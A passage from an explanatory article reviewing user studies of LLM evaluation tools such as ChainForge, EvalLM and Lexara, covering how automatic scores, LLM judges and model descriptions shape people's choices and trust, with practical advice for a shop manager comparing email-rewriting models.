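The instructions required the response to be just the email, a criterion the researchers had written to count against Claude 2, which added explanations around its emails. Six people chose Claude 2 anyway, some because they liked its writing and others because they thought users would find the explanations helpful. If the shop's software sends rewrites straight to customers, the manager can't be so flexible and should probably have a fixed rule that fails any output with extra text.

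Participants then compared several prompts for the model they had chosen. The emails now had to be concise as well, and the researchers had everyone add a chart of response lengths. The chart changed some people's decisions. One noticed that his first prompt gave more consistent lengths and wanted to borrow parts of it for the prompt whose writing he preferred. Another would have picked one prompt as a developer but thought users who saw the chart would pick a different one.

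Arawjo and colleagues suggest that people need several views of the results because each view makes some features easier to notice than others. A chart can bias people toward features that are easy to plot, such as length, over ones that aren't, such as courtesy.

The sessions lasted 75 minutes, and more time might have helped the half of the participants who never got beyond exploring. But Arawjo and colleagues also think that some people, even a few with experience of AI or programming, had trouble imagining how to make their tests more systematic. When participants had to write alternative prompts, 13 of the 21 just made small changes to the one they had been given. ChainForge can compare fifty prompts, but that doesn't help much if the user has only thought of three similar ones. Researchers were there to answer questions, so people working alone might have made less progress.

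Informal exploration was still useful to some people. A graduate student from Indonesia asked several models, in English and Indonesian, what share of Indonesian students go to university. The models gave different figures, and GPT-3.5's answer also changed with the language. She checked the answers against official statistics, found them inaccurate, and said afterwards that she had lost "trust" in AI. Six participants were instead surprised that Claude 2 or PaLM 2 did as well as OpenAI's models or better. Seeing answers side by side can therefore correct expectations that are too high or too low. It's less clear whether it also makes people more careful about scores.

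Arawjo and colleagues also held six interviews with eight people who had already used ChainForge or its code in their own work. Two had adapted the code for a research project. The other six had used the interface, and some had made real decisions with it:

- Two consultants convinced a client to continue with a project.
- A researcher decided that language models weren't reliable enough to clean a column of data.
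- Another researcher, who was extracting information about podcast episodes, found that neither of the OpenAI models was good enough and started looking at models to run locally.

The two rejections are encouraging because they suggest that people don't use ChainForge only to confirm that their idea works. But nobody checked whether the decisions were right, and people who had found the tool unhelpful were less likely to volunteer for an interview.

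Another interviewee kept adjusting a prompt until every bar on the chart reached 100%. He was checking that the output had a consistent format, which a simple rule can measure well. Doing the same with an LLM judge's politeness score would be riskier, because the manager might end up with a prompt that suits the judge's biases, for example by producing longer emails.

### Confidence and quality in EvalLM

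In a study of EvalLM, Kim and colleagues compared the full tool with a version that lacked the LLM judge and the suggestions for improving criteria, so people had to compare the outputs themselves. Twelve people with experience of writing prompts each spent 35 minutes on two tasks, using a different version for each. One task was to write a prompt that explains science to a young child, and the other was to write one that suggests new angles on a news story.

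| Average per person | With the judge | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs evaluated | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Different prompts tried | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Confidence in evaluating outputs (out of 7) | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Satisfaction with the final prompt (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The difference in satisfaction could easily be chance, while the other three are statistically significant. (Kim and colleagues' summary says that people needed 59% fewer revisions with the judge. The averages give 41% fewer, since 5.0 is 59% *of* 8.4.)

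The judge did the scoring, and participants checked only some of its verdicts, mostly those where their prompt had lost, tied or improved. The doubling in outputs therefore doesn't mean that they read twice as many. They were also less likely to notice if the judge was too generous to a prompt that kept winning. Working by hand had a different weakness, since participants judged an average of 47% of their samples on only some of the criteria they had set.

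With the judge, people were much more confident in their evaluations but not clearly happier with their prompts. Kim and colleagues didn't have outsiders assess the prompts because they might have valued different qualities from the ones each participant was aiming for. That is a fair concern, but without an outside assessment we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. People also made fewer revisions with the judge. It may have helped them find a good prompt sooner, or its favorable evaluations may have led them to stop too early.

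Participants rated their trust in the judge at 4.9 out of 7 on average, which Kim and colleagues consider healthy skepticism. They became more doubtful when the judge gave reasons they thought unimportant. Even so, several said they might trust it more than themselves, because they hadn't read every output in full, had judged by feel, or might favor prompts they had written. These are good reasons to want a second opinion, but they don't show that the judge is right. One participant worried about relying on the system too much. Another preferred to work by hand because, with the judge, she focused on satisfying its feedback and used fewer of her own ideas.

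### Two weeks with Lexara

Lexara's study lasted longer and used participants' own work. Two engineers, a designer and three product managers used the tool for two weeks, kept a daily log and gave a final interview. They ran 38 experiments and wrote 57 new test cases. Two people ran ten experiments each, while another ran only two.

In the clearest example of a changed decision, a participant testing GPT-4o mini noticed that some of its charts displayed the data incorrectly. Lexara's line-by-line comparison of the chart specifications confirmed the problem, and the participant switched to Claude Opus 4, feeling "More confident than before!" In another case, two charts looked identical but one had scored lower, and the comparison showed a difference in the tooltips that the participant had missed.

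Other participants found reasons to doubt the scores. One disagreed with Lexara's recommendation of a smaller model because "my tally favored another". Someone noticed that empty charts received high scores, as mentioned earlier, and the participant who had switched to Opus noticed small visual flaws that the metrics had missed.

These examples suggest that Lexara's users didn't simply accept its scores. But a diary can only record errors that people notice, so it would have missed any wrong score a participant accepted without opening the chart. All six participants had also been interviewed during the tool's design, which may have made them more favorable to it, and the study had no comparison group.

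### Do scores change people's choices?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or opinion one sees. To measure it here, researchers would need to compare people's judgments with and without a score. Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, using a tool they had designed with learning engineers, who build educational software.

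The engineers were working on a digital textbook with a chatbot that helps students improve their chapter summaries. The chatbot's last message should send the student back to revise without supplying sentences to copy. Twelve engineers compared 30 pairs of these messages, which a language model had written using five prompts. For half the pairs, they saw only the messages and the background. For the other half, they also saw the results of 20 automatic checks on each message. Some checks looked for false claims or difficult wording, and five used an LLM judge to assess teaching methods, for example by checking whether the message encouraged students to think for themselves.

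The engineers chose Prompt 3's messages 50 times and Prompt 5's 38 times without the checks, and 43 times each with them. Prompt 3 had failed the most checks overall and Prompt 5 the fewest, so the check results probably influenced some choices.

Coscia and colleagues also measured how often people chose the message that had failed fewer checks. If there were no ties, their figures correspond to about 45% of choices without the checks and 61% with them. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the change isn't significant by the researchers' own rule. But that rule is strict, and a rough calculation from the intervals puts the change near the usual threshold for significance. With only 12 people, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

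Agreement between the engineers also rose, from 0.40 to 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are below the usual standard of 0.67. Greater agreement also doesn't mean greater accuracy, because a faulty check that steered everyone toward the same bad message would raise agreement too. Coscia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how accurate their checks are in education.

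The study therefore can't show whether people relied on the checks when the checks were right and overruled them when they were wrong. Some people relied on them more than others. One engineer sometimes picked a message just because it passed more checks. Another stopped trusting the check for guided questioning after disagreeing with how it worked, and a third mostly ignored the results because they had little to do with the official judging criteria.

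People didn't always describe their own behavior accurately. Two engineers said their choices tended to match the checks, but when the checks were visible, both more often chose the message that had failed more of them. They may have been thinking only of the checks they cared about. Either way, this is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure trust by asking people, including EvalLM's.

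### What people hear about a model beforehand

A larger experiment tested a related question without a comparison tool. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4, to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Each person first saw a page with a model's name and its ratings for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the people the page was accurate, for a third it described a stronger model than the one they would use, and for the rest it described a weaker one.

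Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The gap was about two-thirds of the typical spread in ratings (Cohen's *d* = 0.66). The first group also gave higher ratings for usefulness and ease of use, averaging 4.21 out of 5 compared with 3.96 (*d* = 0.43).

Unsurprisingly, people believed the page before they had tried anything. More importantly, the gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, and the description had no clear effect on it.

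How well people did on the tasks also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. The predictors were whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it. The finding about performance is less certain, because GPT-5 graded the work and its grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other about equally weakly. Such noisy grades could hide a real link between performance and opinion.

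Each person used only one model, so the effect might be smaller when people can see two answers to the same request. It might also be larger if the tool names both models, because people may then compare their reputations. The shop's manager would do better to ask the staff how they like model A's rewrites before announcing that it won the test, because otherwise their answers will partly reflect the announcement.

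LLM judges may need similar protection. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that seeing earlier scores can make a judge less independent. When the manager has a new judge rescore last month's rewrites, the judge's prompt should not include the old scores.

### Interface measures against over-trust

Lexara hides its overview until scoring ends and links each recommendation to the results behind it. Both features are meant to keep people from relying too heavily on its overall scores. Palani and Setlur didn't test them separately, so we don't know how much either one helps.

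Users can see individual scores in the table while the overview is hidden, so they can still form an early opinion. The finished overview could also anchor them as strongly as a partial one, particularly since it recommends a specific model and prompt. The links help only if people follow them. Some participants checked the outputs, but Palani and Setlur don't report how often people accepted a recommendation without doing so.

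Another option is to hide model names. Palani and Setlur did this when they first had analysts compare outputs, and Morabito and colleagues recommend it for any evaluation that depends on people's opinions. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues supports this only indirectly, because it showed that descriptions affect ratings but had no group that used an unnamed model. They also note that hiding the name helps little if people can recognize the model from its writing. ChainForge puts the model's name on every response, so the manager would have to export the rewrites to a spreadsheet, remove the names and shuffle the rows.

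The ChainForge study gives suggestive evidence that showing several views of the results helps. People revised their opinions after seeing a chart, but there was no comparison group without one. In the Evalet study, which was a more direct test, the extra detail helped people find problems with the judge's verdicts. More detail isn't always better, though. Some of Coscia and colleagues' participants found the underlined text confusing and said that each additional visual aid helped less than the last.

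A tool could also ask for the user's own judgment before it reveals the score. EvalGen, by Shankar and colleagues, partly does this by having users grade outputs before they see how well the automatic checks matched. The LLM Comparator user who tried to guess the scores did much the same.

Ten of the 12 people in the education study chose this order without being told to, and often looked at the checks only if they were still undecided. One described choosing a message, finding that the checks disagreed, and reconsidering the whole decision. That is probably the best way to use a score, because the score can reveal something the reader missed without replacing the reader's opinion. But since everyone picked their own order, the study can't show whether judging first led to better decisions. Judging first could also make people too attached to their first impression. Coscia and colleagues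 call one common approach "Pick first, then justify", which hints at that risk.

The manager can try this in an ordinary spreadsheet by putting two rewrites of each of ten drafts side by side, with no names or scores, and marking the better one in each pair. The manager would then reread the pairs where the judge chose differently. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the judge's error rate, but they may reveal an obvious pattern, such as the judge always preferring the longer email. In Lexara, users can hide columns in the results table, so someone evaluating charts could hide the scores and read the outputs first.

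### What happens after the choice

None of the studies of ChainForge, EvalLM, Lexara or the education tool tracked the chosen model or prompt in everyday use. EvalLM's participants stopped after 35 minutes with prompts they liked, and Lexara's participants finished with opinions about ten models. Coscia and colleagues used real students' conversations, but they didn't test whether the winning messages led students to write better summaries.

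A choice that looks good in the tool can make little difference later. If the shop's employees edit every rewrite before sending it, two models with different politeness scores may lead to nearly identical emails. A model with a slightly lower score might even save them more time because its mistakes are easier to spot and correct.

A tool can also be worth using even if it doesn't improve the final choice. EvalLM's participants found the work less mentally demanding with the judge, rating it 3.9 compared with 5.6 by hand. That is a benefit if both methods lead to equally good prompts, but if the judge leads people to worse ones, correcting the emails may cancel out the effort saved. The shop could check by keeping the original rewrites and counting how many the staff have to change.
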